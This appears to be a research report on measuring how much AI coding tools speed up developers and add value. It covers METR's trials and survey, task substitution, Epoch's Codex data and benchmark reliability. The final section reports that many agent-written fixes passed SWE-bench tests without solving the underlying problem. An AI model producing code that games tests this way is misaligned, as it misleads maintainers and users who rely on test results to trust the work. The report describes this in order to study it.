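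The factors also cover only the time people spend with Claude Code. Deng gives the example of a researcher who codes with it for four hours at a factor of 4, then spends four hours in meetings, where AI makes no difference. Without AI, the day's work would have taken 4 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 20 hours instead of eight, so the overall gain is 20/8, or 2.5.

Even 2.5 is too high if the researcher has no use for 16 hours' worth of coding. Suppose they used to spend four hours coding by hand and four in meetings, and have no more coding to do than before. AI cuts the coding to one hour and the day's work from eight hours to five, a speedup of only 1.6 times.

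The upper bound is "soft" because the true gain could be higher in some cases. If the researcher also used a chatbot for other work and gained even more from it, their overall gain could exceed the factor for coding, though Deng doubts this happened at METR. Anthropic found that Claude overestimated the length of short tasks and underestimated that of long ones. If GPT-5 has the same tendency, the factor could be too low for someone who gives agents very large tasks.

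Even G's factor of 2.11, the lowest of the seven, means 53% less time. In METR's second trial, the results for new developers ruled out a saving that large on the tasks they submitted. The two findings are compatible, partly because they leave out opposite kinds of work. Developers withheld tasks from the trial when they expected AI to save them a lot of time, whereas people don't open Claude Code for tasks where they expect it to save them little. The average saving across all of a programmer's coding is probably between the two, but METR's staff and the trial's developers differ too much for a comparison to show where.

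### Do more agents save more time?

A ran the most agents and had the highest time savings factor. The pattern also holds among the other six, for whom the correlation between the two columns in the table is about 0.95. Deng believes that working with several agents may substantially increase the factor, but says her data cannot establish that it does.

Some of this relationship comes from how she counts time. If someone uses two sessions in the same ten minutes, the estimate of how long the work would take without AI includes the work from both, while the ten minutes count only once. That is reasonable if the person got both pieces of work done, but it can explain only part of the difference between people. A's factor is 5.5 times G's, although A ran only 2.2 times as many agents. Dividing each factor by the number of agents gives 5.0 for A and 2.0 for G.

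A's way of working suggests another explanation. A writes detailed plans and instructions for checking the results, and an agent then sometimes runs for one to three hours or longer. This would produce a high factor even with a single agent, since the person types very little, and it leaves A free to start more agents. Unattended work could therefore increase both the factor and the number of agents, even if running more agents did not itself raise the factor.

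Practice and skill could do the same. Among the six staff other than A, those who used Claude Code for more hours a day tended to have higher factors (correlation about 0.81). Seven people are far too few to tell these explanations apart.

Two experiments come closer to testing whether running more agents in parallel raises productivity, but neither settles the question. Long and colleagues had 16 developers do similar sets of short tasks with and without ParallelPilot, a program for planning and monitoring several sessions. With the program, developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and had an average of one more agent running at peak. But the program also helped them plan the work and see which agents needed attention, so the extra agent may not have caused the gain.

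*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) compares 2,124 runs in which three coding agents worked either step by step or with several subagents at once. Working in parallel used more tokens, the units of text that models process. Its effect on success varied between tools and tasks, so splitting work among more agents didn't reliably get more of it done. The experiment did not measure how much human time parallel agents save.

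A more direct test would give the same people comparable lists of tasks, then randomly limit them to one session on some days and let them run several on others. For future trials, Deng recommends letting participants work on several issues at once, or giving them larger issues they can divide among agents.

### Epoch AI's estimate for Codex

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, adapted Deng's method to study people who build an AI product. The code for OpenAI's Codex is public, so Epoch could examine finished pull requests instead of private transcripts. It collected 7,524 pull requests merged between April 2025 and June 2026, and focused on the work of 41 core contributors.

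Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each estimated how long one experienced engineer would need to produce each change without AI, and Epoch used the middle estimate. It divided those hours evenly among the days when people had saved work on the change, then added up each contributor's hours for each day.

Epoch does not know how long the contributors worked, so it cannot calculate a time savings factor. Instead, it counts the days on which a contributor's output would have taken at least 24 hours by hand, which is more than an engineer could normally produce even by working around the clock.

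| Quarter | Days of work by core contributors | At least 12 hours by hand | At least 24 hours by hand (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% (0.7% to 5.8%) |
| July to September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% (0.3% to 1.8%) |
| October to December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% (0.5% to 2.0%) |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% (4.1% to 6.5%) |
| April to June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% (6.8% to 9.9%) |

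Epoch's summary compares the first and last figures in the final column, 2.0% and 8.2%, but the 2.0% represents only two days out of 101. The second half of 2025 is a better starting point because it includes about 1,000 days. The share was around 1% then, which makes the later rise steeper. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if every day were independent, although the same 41 people did all the work.

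The increase is consistent with AI saving these engineers more and more time, but Epoch had no comparison group working without AI. A change in habits, such as how often engineers save their work, could also have contributed. If someone works on a change for three days and saves it once, Epoch assigns all the hours to a single day.

The three models largely agreed on which changes were bigger, but their estimates of how long the changes would take differed much more. For the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, so one model could estimate 24 hours where another estimated about ten. This disagreement affects the trend less than the percentages, as long as the models make similar errors for code from both years. Epoch did not check its estimates against human ones, and it warns that Deng's validation does not apply to them because her judge worked from transcripts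 of whole sessions.

Deng's method gives much larger estimates of work than Epoch's. In January 2026, B's output at METR on an average day would have taken about 26 hours without AI. The core Codex contributors reached 24 hours on only about one day in 20 that quarter. Epoch counts only work that the project accepted, while Deng's transcripts also include code that people later threw away and work never meant to become a pull request, such as A's comparison of 23 tools.

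Epoch still regards its figures as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently.

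## Why time saved differs from value produced

Completion times measure AI's effect on productivity only if people would do the same tasks, to the same standard, without it. Some developers in METR's second trial said coding agents had shifted their work towards tasks that suit AI. Some also said the quality of their code, tests and documentation depended on whether they could use AI. METR judged these problems less severe than the refusals and withheld tasks, but warned that the time differences in its trial may not represent differences in value.

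Differences in code quality could bias the result either way. If a developer with AI finishes a fix in 50 minutes instead of 60 and also writes tests they would otherwise have skipped, the time saved understates the gain. If the resulting code takes longer to maintain, the time saved overstates the gain. METR did not publish a comparison of the quality of work done with and without AI.

Kwa reanalyzed data from the first trial for the ten developers who had finished tasks both with and without AI. Their pull requests added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa calls the estimate "sketchy", and the extra lines could be useful tests or padding. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times. After companies adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and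 drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. METR's trials would capture only part of this extra work, because they count the time a developer spends on revisions but not the reviewer's time.

### Three measures of uplift

METR calls the change in people's choice of work *task substitution*, which means shifting one's time towards tasks that AI has made cheap. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, published in May 2026, METR distinguishes a person's old tasks from their new ones. The old tasks are what they would do on a typical day before AI was available, in 2021 for example. The new tasks are what they do on a typical day once they have AI, including any work they still do by hand. This gives three measures of uplift:

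- *Uplift on old tasks* is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- *Uplift on new tasks* is the same ratio for the new tasks.
- *Uplift in value* is the value of what the person produces with AI, divided by the value of what they would produce without it in the same working time. They may do different tasks in the two cases.

Under certain assumptions, METR shows that

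uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Uplift in value is at least as large as uplift on old tasks. Suppose someone's old tasks fill an eight-hour day by hand but take six hours with AI, an uplift of 8/6, or 1.33. With AI, this person could do a third more of everything they used to do, and so produce a third more value. If they choose a different mix of tasks, that mix must be worth at least as much to them.

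The other half of the inequality depends on what the person chose before they had AI. Suppose their new tasks take eight hours with AI and would take 12 without it, an uplift of 1.5. Without AI, they could have done two thirds of this work in a day and produced two thirds of its value. They did their old tasks instead, so those must have been worth at least that much. The new day's work is therefore worth at most 1.5 times the old day's.

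Economists have used this reasoning since the 1920s to measure the cost of living. When prices change, people buy different things, so estimates of how much better or worse off they are depend on whether economists use the cost of the old shopping basket or the new one. Here, the time a task takes plays the role of its price.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) assumes that people divide a fixed amount of time between tasks to produce as much value as possible, and that doing twice as much of every task produces twice the value. The second assumption is doubtful for an engineer whose colleagues have no use for twice as many documents. The paper also defines the gain in value from AI in a way that works when value has no natural unit, such as revenue or finished papers. The gain is how many times longer someone would need without AI to produce work of equal value. If doubling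 the work doubles the value, this equals the value produced with AI divided by the value produced without it.

People also need to know how much AI speeds up each task to divide their time well, and the developers in METR's first trial thought it was saving them time when it was not. METR adds that the assumptions can fail because people may use AI on a task to learn the tool, their employer may not reward them for the most valuable work, and there is no standard way to divide a day's work into tasks. METR accepts that such problems could reverse the inequalities. For instance, if an engineer neglects important work because running agents is more fun, the value of their work could rise by less than the uplift on their old tasks, or even fall.

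### Documents and pull requests

METR illustrates the three measures with an engineer who works eight hours a day, half on documents and half on pull requests. Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document, and the engineer still splits the day evenly between them.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
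| Time per document | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Time per pull request | 1 hour | ½ hour |
| Documents per day | 4 | 4 |
| Pull requests per day | 4 | 8 |

The old tasks, four documents and four pull requests, take eight hours by hand and six with AI, so the uplift is 8/6, or +33%. The new tasks, four documents and eight pull requests, would take 12 hours by hand and take eight with AI, so the uplift is 12/8, or +50%.

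To calculate the uplift in value, METR defines value as the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. Under this formula, each kind of work is worth more when there is more of the other, and the engineer does best by spending half the day on each, however fast AI makes either. The value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, an increase of 41%.

The increase in value depends on the formula used to calculate it. If a pull request were useless without an accompanying document, the engineer would need an hour and a half for each pair and finish 5⅓ pairs a day instead of four. Value would then rise by only 33%, the same as the uplift on old tasks, because the engineer would still be doing the old mix of work.

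In METR's more extreme example, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, while a document takes an hour either way. In half a day, the engineer used to complete 0.8 of a pull request and now completes four. The tasks that used to fill an eight-hour day now take 4.8 hours, and the tasks the engineer now completes in a day would have taken 4 + 20 = 24 hours by hand. Value rises from √(4 × 0.8) = 1.79 to √(4 × 4) = 4.

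| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks (time) | +33% | +67% |
| Uplift in value | +41% | +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks (time) | +50% | +200% |

The two measures of time differ by 17 percentage points in the milder case and 133 in the extreme one. A researcher who timed the engineer's current work would correctly report that AI had tripled the engineer's speed, even though the output was worth only a little over twice as much as before. As AI improves more at some tasks than at others, time saved becomes a worse measure of value produced.

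### Cadillac tasks

The gap is widest for tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks", and they add much less value than the time saved suggests. The name comes from *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), which compares AI to making a Cadillac as cheap as a Toyota, as opposed to lowering the price of all cars. Someone who buys the Cadillac at that price gains something, but less than the full discount, because they were never willing to pay the original price.

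Cunningham imagines spending five minutes a day using ChatGPT to do literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand. This is a speedup of about 100 times and seems to fit 16 hours of work into an eight-hour day, but few people would spend eight hours a day on literature reviews without ChatGPT.

One of *Formal Uplift*'s two authors started building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app from a single request. Each app would once have taken months. Earlier tools had made such apps easier to build, but not easy enough to be worth the effort. Cunningham and Whitfill still consider the gain in value modest, because this person had built almost no apps before, which suggests that the apps were not worth much compared with the work they required. Kwa gives examples from METR's staff, who have used AI to diagram how a project's tasks depend on each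 other and to redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check.

The time AI saves can far exceed the value it adds. Suppose someone works 40 hours a week and spends one of them getting an agent to build an app that would take 100 hours by hand. The app is worth as much to them as two hours of their ordinary work, and AI does not help with anything else. The week's work would have taken 139 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 139/40, or nearly 3.5 times. The uplift on old tasks is zero. The value of the week's work rises by 2.5%, from 40 hours' worth of ordinary work to 41.

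Such work still has some value. If the app were worth less than an hour of ordinary work, building it would waste the hour. Kwa uses this argument to set a minimum value. AI makes most METR staff less than 25 times as fast at writing barely useful code, so code that would take an hour by hand takes them more than 4% of an hour with AI, and should be worth at least that much core programming time. The minimum does not apply if people write the code because they enjoy it, which Kwa thinks does happen.

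Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers report being two to ten times as productive while national productivity statistics show only modest growth. Cadillac tasks are also one reason why the time savings factors from METR's Claude Code transcripts are only an upper bound.

### What this means for METR's trials

Developers in METR's trials had some reason to leave out tasks worth doing only with AI, since they might have to do them without it. In a footnote to its 2026 survey, METR says the resulting mix of tasks is plausibly somewhere between the old and the new. If so, the trials measured neither uplift on old tasks nor uplift on new ones. Uplift in value should lie between those two, and the trial results may as well, but this doesn't mean that the trials measured value.

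The difference probably mattered little in the first trial, because METR saw few signs that access to AI was changing which tasks people did. By the second trial, some developers told METR that AI was changing which tasks they did.

Task substitution also affects how to interpret the tasks that developers withheld from the second trial. One developer withheld tasks that they expected to take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Including such tasks would increase the measured time saving. But if the developer would never have spent 20 hours on one of them, doing it with AI adds less value than 18 hours of their ordinary work. Leaving these tasks out may therefore make METR's estimate much too low as a measure of time saved on current work, but less so as a measure of value.

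### Anthropic's estimate for the whole economy

METR applies the same argument to Anthropic's calculation that the AI models of 2025 could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years, roughly doubling its recent rate. Anthropic based this figure on Claude's estimates of the time saved in 100,000 chats, and assumed that everyone adopts AI within the ten years and that the models do not improve.

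METR summarizes Anthropic's estimate as a total gain of roughly 17%. The calculation starts from O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks involved in each occupation. People regularly use Claude for about 11% of these tasks, weighted by wages. Claude's estimates imply that these tasks then take 80% less time, which makes them five times as fast. Multiplying 0.11 by the natural logarithm of 5 gives about 0.18. With less rounding in the inputs, the result is METR's 17%, or Anthropic's 1.8% a year over a decade.

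The multiplication comes from Hulten's theorem, a standard way to add up productivity gains across an economy. It is accurate for small gains, but for a fivefold speedup it works only if people keep spending the same share of their time on the tasks that AI speeds up. Whether they do depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how strongly people shift towards a task when it takes less time. If the elasticity is 1, the share stays constant. If it is below 1, the share falls, and if it is above 1, the share rises.

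Cunningham calculated how much output would rise if AI made people five times as fast at tasks that take up 10% of their time. The answer depends on the elasticity and on whether the 10% describes their time before they had AI or after.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if the tasks took 10% of time before AI | Gain if they take 10% of time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
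| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 8.7% |

Anthropic's method corresponds to the row for an elasticity of 1. At other elasticities, the same speedup and the same 10% of working time could produce a gain less than half or more than twice as large.

METR thinks Anthropic's 17% result is probably too high because people substitute within each O*NET task. Anthropic weighted tasks by how people spent their time before AI, and METR would normally expect a measure based on old tasks to be too low. But one O*NET task, for example, covers translating written material, from news reports to legal documents. Claude may well translate a paragraph into French five times as fast as a person could alone. If translators give Claude only the passages that suit it, or use it to translate things that nobody would have paid for before, the fivefold speedup does not apply to everything they used to translate.

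If only a fifth of the old work within each O*NET task becomes five times as fast and the rest does not speed up, the share of work that speeds up falls from 11% to 2.2%, and the estimated gain falls from 17% to about 3.5%. These numbers are invented, but METR argues that the chats alone cannot rule them out. With enough substitution within tasks, even an enormous speedup in the chats could come with almost no gain in value.

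Anthropic acknowledged much of this. It wrote that its method treats Claude's estimates as reliable averages for every instance of a task, and that people probably use Claude for the instances where they expect it to help most. It also had no data on the time people spend checking and finishing Claude's work after a chat ends. Some of its other choices lower the estimate, such as assuming no gain on tasks that were not in its sample. METR gives good reasons to doubt the 17% but does not offer a replacement figure.

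### Asking people about value

METR then asked people about value directly. *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* reports the survey, conducted between February and April 2026. The 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked them to judge value by what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable".

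Respondents answered three questions about the value of their work and a separate one about speed. For the value questions, they estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The first of these is close to Cunningham and Whitfill's time-based definition.

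The median answer for speed was 3x, equivalent to 67% less time. The medians for value ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question. Only one of the value questions covered other years, and its medians were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026, and a forecast of 2.5x for March 2027.

METR's framework predicts a larger gain in speed than in value if people had their new tasks in mind when they answered the speed question. METR was surprised that the gap was not larger. It had expected many respondents to use AI for things like small websites, which they might build 30 times as fast as by hand. Someone who spends a tenth of the week on such a website and works no faster on anything else would have a speedup of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times, with little added value. Either people do less of this work than METR thought, or they did not fully separate value from speed when they answered.

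Answers to the three value questions also differed in ways METR could not explain. Someone who would have needed two months to do last month's work without AI should also say they would have produced half the value, but the answers to these two questions were noticeably inconsistent. METR had also expected larger answers to the question about copies, because several people lose time coordinating, but it did not clearly find them. Whether the typical gain looks like 40% or 100% therefore depends a good deal on the question's wording.

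### How reliable are the answers?

The survey's respondents do not represent technical workers in general. METR found people through GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X, and its own staff and their contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. METR paid about 70% of them, an average of $200 each, which may have attracted some people with no interest in the subject.

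Most people's answers were at least moderately consistent, and METR's medians mostly stay the same under stricter or looser rules for removing careless responses, though the median for speed is more sensitive to these rules. But consistent answers can still be wrong. METR notes that the figure respondents recalled for March 2025, 1.3x, is close to what developers in its first trial believed at about that time. Those developers' forecasts implied that AI would make them 32% faster, but it slowed them down. The survey's respondents may remember accurately what they thought in early 2025 and still be wrong about what AI was doing for them.

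METR's own staff, who reported the smallest gains in value, may have known from the first trial that people tend to overestimate and corrected for it. Alternatively, they may have corrected too much, do work that AI helps with less, or have fewer chances to switch to tasks where it helps more. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which would mean the other groups' answers are too high, but the survey data can't show which explanation is right.

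METR examined seven people who had claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could review public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others because what they wrote about AI did not match its sense of what agents could do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity. It did not have enough information to judge the other two.

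This review is informal, and METR admits that it left a lot of room for the researchers' own biases. Valuable work may also be invisible to outsiders. More importantly, seven extreme answers out of 349 have almost no effect on a median, so the review is a reason to distrust claims of 10x, but it is weak evidence on whether the typical respondent's 2x is too high. METR considers averages of this size plausible, but suspects that people would give lower answers if they thought about the questions for longer.

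### Why METR still uses surveys

Surveys are cheap and easy for a company to run among its own staff, and they can cover people and kinds of work that no trial has reached. METR defends them by arguing that every other method has weaknesses too. Benchmarks may cover only tasks that are easy to score, and records of how people use AI come mostly from those who find it useful. Randomized trials are well controlled but expensive, and it can be hard to tell what time saved on a particular set of tasks implies for AI research. In its February post, METR was already optimistic that carefully chosen survey questions, combined with studies of how people spend their time, could be informative.

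METR has been much less impressed by some AI companies' surveys. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence.

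In March 2026, according to Kwa, the median respondent to a survey at Anthropic said that AI had increased their output fourfold. The medians in METR's survey for the same month were 2x for value and 3x for speed. Anthropic's staff may gain more from AI than other technical workers, but the different questions could also explain part of the gap. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff have answered such surveys by thinking of the tasks they now do with AI, which would make the gains look larger than they are.

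METR recommends that AI companies ask about value, survey enough people, and question managers or researchers who study productivity, since they may judge an employee's gains more objectively than the employee does. Even a perfect answer would describe only individual employees, while METR ultimately wants to know how fast AI research as a whole is moving. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that when METR assessed that question at Anthropic between August and October 2026, it used staff surveys alongside interviews and data on computing power, staffing and model performance.

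METR would also like to question the same 349 people again in March 2027 and compare the gains they report with the 2.5x they forecast. This would show whether their expectations about AI were consistent over time, but not whether either figure was true. For stronger evidence, METR suggests repeating its question about giving up AI for a month, and then taking AI away from some respondents.

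## Experiments in which everyone does the same task

In its February 2026 post, METR named six kinds of research it planned to pursue because of the problems with its second trial:

- shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay
- trials in which each developer uses AI for all their tasks or for none
- experiments in which everyone does a task set by the researchers
- tests of AI agents working alone
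- questionnaires, together with studies of how people spend their time
- observational data, from public records of code to transcripts of people working with agents

The remaining options for an experiment are short trials, fixed tasks and tests of agents. Randomizing by developer would probably drive away even more developers, and questionnaires and observational data are not experiments.

### Shorter trials with higher pay

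A short, well-paid trial would change METR's design the least. Developers would still work on their own projects, and METR would still compare work with AI to work without it. METR hopes more developers would then do the tasks under the conditions it assigned.

If METR went back to paying $150 an hour without spending more on pay in total, it could afford a third of the hours and would collect about a third of the tasks. The standard error would grow by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. The confidence interval for the second trial's overall time saving of 6% would run from 23% less time to 14% more, instead of from 16% less to 5% more. The higher rate could still be worthwhile if it brought back the developers who gain most from AI.

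Higher pay would not restore any skill people have lost at working without AI. *Cyborg evals*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this loss is already significant, and gives the hypothetical example of a task that took people eight hours in 2024 and now takes them 20 hours without AI.

### Setting the task

METR's first trial was new in letting developers choose their own tasks. In a simpler design, the *fixed-task experiment*, researchers set a task and compare how people do on it under different conditions. Participants can't withhold the tasks they would hate to do by hand. The task is equally difficult for everyone, so no forecasts are needed to adjust for difficulty. Researchers can also score all the results on one scale, whereas METR's trials timed hundreds of different tasks without comparing the quality of the work.

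However, participants would no longer be working on code they know well. If the task is new to everyone, AI may help more than it would in a maintainer's ordinary work. The result also depends heavily on which task the researchers choose. Recruiting more people makes the estimate for that task more precise, but it doesn't show whether AI would help as much with a different one.

People who repeat a task remember their first attempt, so researchers have to compare different people and lose some precision, as they would if they randomized by developer. A fixed task also does not by itself help with recruitment, because some participants would still have had to work without AI in the version METR described in February.

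### The November pilot

METR changed that part of the design in the pilot it published on 30 November 2026. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave every participant an AI model, randomly assigning either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, which came out about four months later. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same *fine-tuning* script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller set of examples.

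METR found that participants using Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight. They were about 1.8 times as fast (8/4.4), meaning they took 45% less time. METR published the pilot in *Notes*, its series for rough updates.

The pilot measures time differently from the two trials. A bug fix is eventually finished, but a script can nearly always be made a little faster, so METR compared how long the groups took to reach the same performance. A comparison of their final scripts would be harder to interpret. Suppose the script takes an hour at first, the Opus 4.6 group gets it down to 20 minutes, and the Fable 5 group gets it down to 16. The Fable 5 group's script takes 20% less time to run, but that doesn't mean the group was 20% more productive, because each further minute is usually harder to remove than the last.

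Comparing times can be misleading when progress levels off. If a group had nearly stopped improving after six hours, its performance at eight hours would be almost the same as at six. Dividing six by 4.4 gives a speedup of only 1.4. Researchers using this measure therefore need to look at performance throughout the task, not just at the end.

The speedup also applies only to active human time. This is a sensible way to measure how much a person can get done, but METR worries about how soon AI research will produce the next models. If people give Fable 5 longer jobs to do alone, the work could take 45% fewer human hours without being finished 45% sooner.

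The pilot's task, making training code run faster, is part of AI research. In that respect the pilot is closer to METR's real concern than the two trials, which studied open-source developers as a stand-in for engineers at AI companies.

The most important change is that nobody has to work without AI. This removes the main reason developers gave for refusing to join the second trial or withholding tasks from it, although some people may still dislike being given the older model. But the pilot compares two models, so its result does not show how much either helps compared with no AI. The result is compatible with several possibilities. If Opus 4.6 makes people three times as fast at this task, Fable 5 makes them 5.4 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 makes no difference, Fable 5 makes them 1.8 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slows them to 84% of their normal speed, as AI did in METR's first trial, Fable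 5 makes them 1.5 times as fast.

A better model may also matter less in ordinary work. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, describes a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard on what happened when a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026. Most people who relied on it in Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8, and projects merged these developers' work at almost the same rate as before. Hua also found no reliable rise in merged work after five model upgrades in 2026.

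This result does not contradict METR's pilot. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so the developers lost less than the difference METR measured. They could also choose easier work during the interruption, and reviewers may limit how much code gets merged whichever model people use. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a 1.8-fold speedup on one script means 1.8 times as much finished software.

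### Linking one model to the next

METR could in principle link such comparisons across generations of models, without anyone having to work without AI. If a later experiment found that people worked 1.5 times as fast with a new model as with Fable 5, METR could multiply that by the 1.8 for Fable 5 relative to Opus 4.6. The result would be that people worked 2.7 times as fast with the new model as with Opus 4.6. Government statisticians link price indexes from year to year in a similar way because the goods on sale keep changing.

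The uncertainty grows with each comparison in the chain. If each comparison has a standard error of 0.2 on the log scale, a single result of 1.8 has an interval from 1.2 to 2.7. Three such results multiply to 5.8, with an interval from 3.0 to 11.5.

The multiplication also assumes that every experiment measures the same kind of work, which will be hard to ensure. A later model may do in a few minutes, with hardly any help, what takes someone a day with Opus 4.6. METR would then have to set a harder task, and the two ratios would describe different kinds of work. Tasks that are easy to score are especially convenient for these experiments, but they are also the easiest for AI companies to train their models on. The linked figure could therefore grow much faster than people's productivity in the rest of their work.

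The participants change as well. By the time METR tests the next model, people may have forgotten how to work around Fable 5's weaknesses, or may not bother to. They would then do worse with Fable 5 than when it was new, which would make the next model look better by comparison. This is a milder form of the problem with asking people to work without AI.

To estimate the benefit of AI over no AI, METR would still need at least one comparison with people working by hand. The second trial made such a comparison, but METR considers the resulting estimate unreliable. Returning developers in that trial took 18% less time with the tools of late 2025, so they worked 1.22 times as fast. Multiplying 1.22 by 1.8 gives about 2.2, but that figure would combine bug fixes in familiar projects with work on a single training script, and it would leave out any improvement between the late-2025 tools and Opus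 4.6.

METR also has records of how long people took to do the tasks it uses to calculate time horizons. These records could provide a baseline from before people became so dependent on AI. However, most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less, and newer models can do many of them without human help.

### Agents working alone

When METR tests agents alone, it does not have to persuade developers to work without AI, and it can repeat the test whenever a company releases a new model. But such tests do not measure how much AI speeds up developers' work. A developer may save hours with an agent that fails at most tasks if it finds the right part of the code, and may save very little with one that usually succeeds if everything it does has to be checked.

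METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. In early 2026, it called even its expanded set "nearly saturated", meaning the best models could do almost all of it. It has since added longer and more open-ended work. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

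Much of the clearest progress is on *verifiable* tasks, where a program can check the answer. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on such tasks. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR was uncertain, but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research.

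Models are weaker when the work requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's newer tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The test designs have improved somewhat, with METR rating Claude Opus 5.5's "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. If both reports are right, METR can rate a design above the bar even when its staff don't find it useful.

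Epoch AI found a similar shortfall on real tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities.

### Code that passes the tests

In March 2026, METR measured how far automatic scores can differ from the judgement of people who would have to maintain the code. It used SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark made from real issues in open-source projects. An agent writes a fix for an issue, and the benchmark counts the issue as solved if the fix passes a set of automated tests.

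The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written contributions to three of these projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The agents that wrote them dated from mid-2024 to mid- or late 2025. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

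Reviewers sometimes reject good code, so the researchers also had the maintainers review human-written patches known to be good. They used the acceptance rate for these patches to adjust the AI's. For example, if maintainers accept 80% of the human patches and 40% of the AI's, the AI's adjusted acceptance rate is 40/80, or 50%. METR's figure of roughly half includes this adjustment. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* gives a rejection rate of between half and two thirds, depending on the model.

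daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* found that the share of agents' contributions that maintainers would merge was, on average, 24 percentage points below the agents' benchmark score. It also found weaker evidence that the maintainers' ratings had improved more slowly than the scores. If that is right, benchmarks exaggerate how fast agents are improving as well as how capable they are.

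Maintainers rejected some contributions for poor code quality and others for breaking unrelated code. Many had a more basic fault. According to The Decoder, they passed the tests without fixing the underlying problem. Tests check only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, so a fix can pass them all and still fail in a case that a maintainer would spot.

METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the agents could do. Each agent submitted its code without feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises after a reviewer comments. Some of the rejected code may have needed only a few more minutes of work. The useful figure for estimating uplift would be the time someone needs to turn an agent's attempt into code that the project accepts, which a merge rate does not measure. The study also covers only three projects, and its agents are now at least a year old.

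Automatic tests can also reject good solutions, because the tests in a pull request are often written to check one particular solution, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out. METR's study shows how often maintainers disagreed with a pass, but correcting a benchmark score would also require knowing how many good solutions failed.

Using another AI model as the reviewer does not reliably solve the problem. For the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, researchers built an AI judge to decide whether a client would accept an AI's work, such as floor plans and 3D models. They adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%. On two newer models, the judge accepted far more work than people did. A judge that accepts too much work as models improve would be especially misleading in a study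 of change over time.

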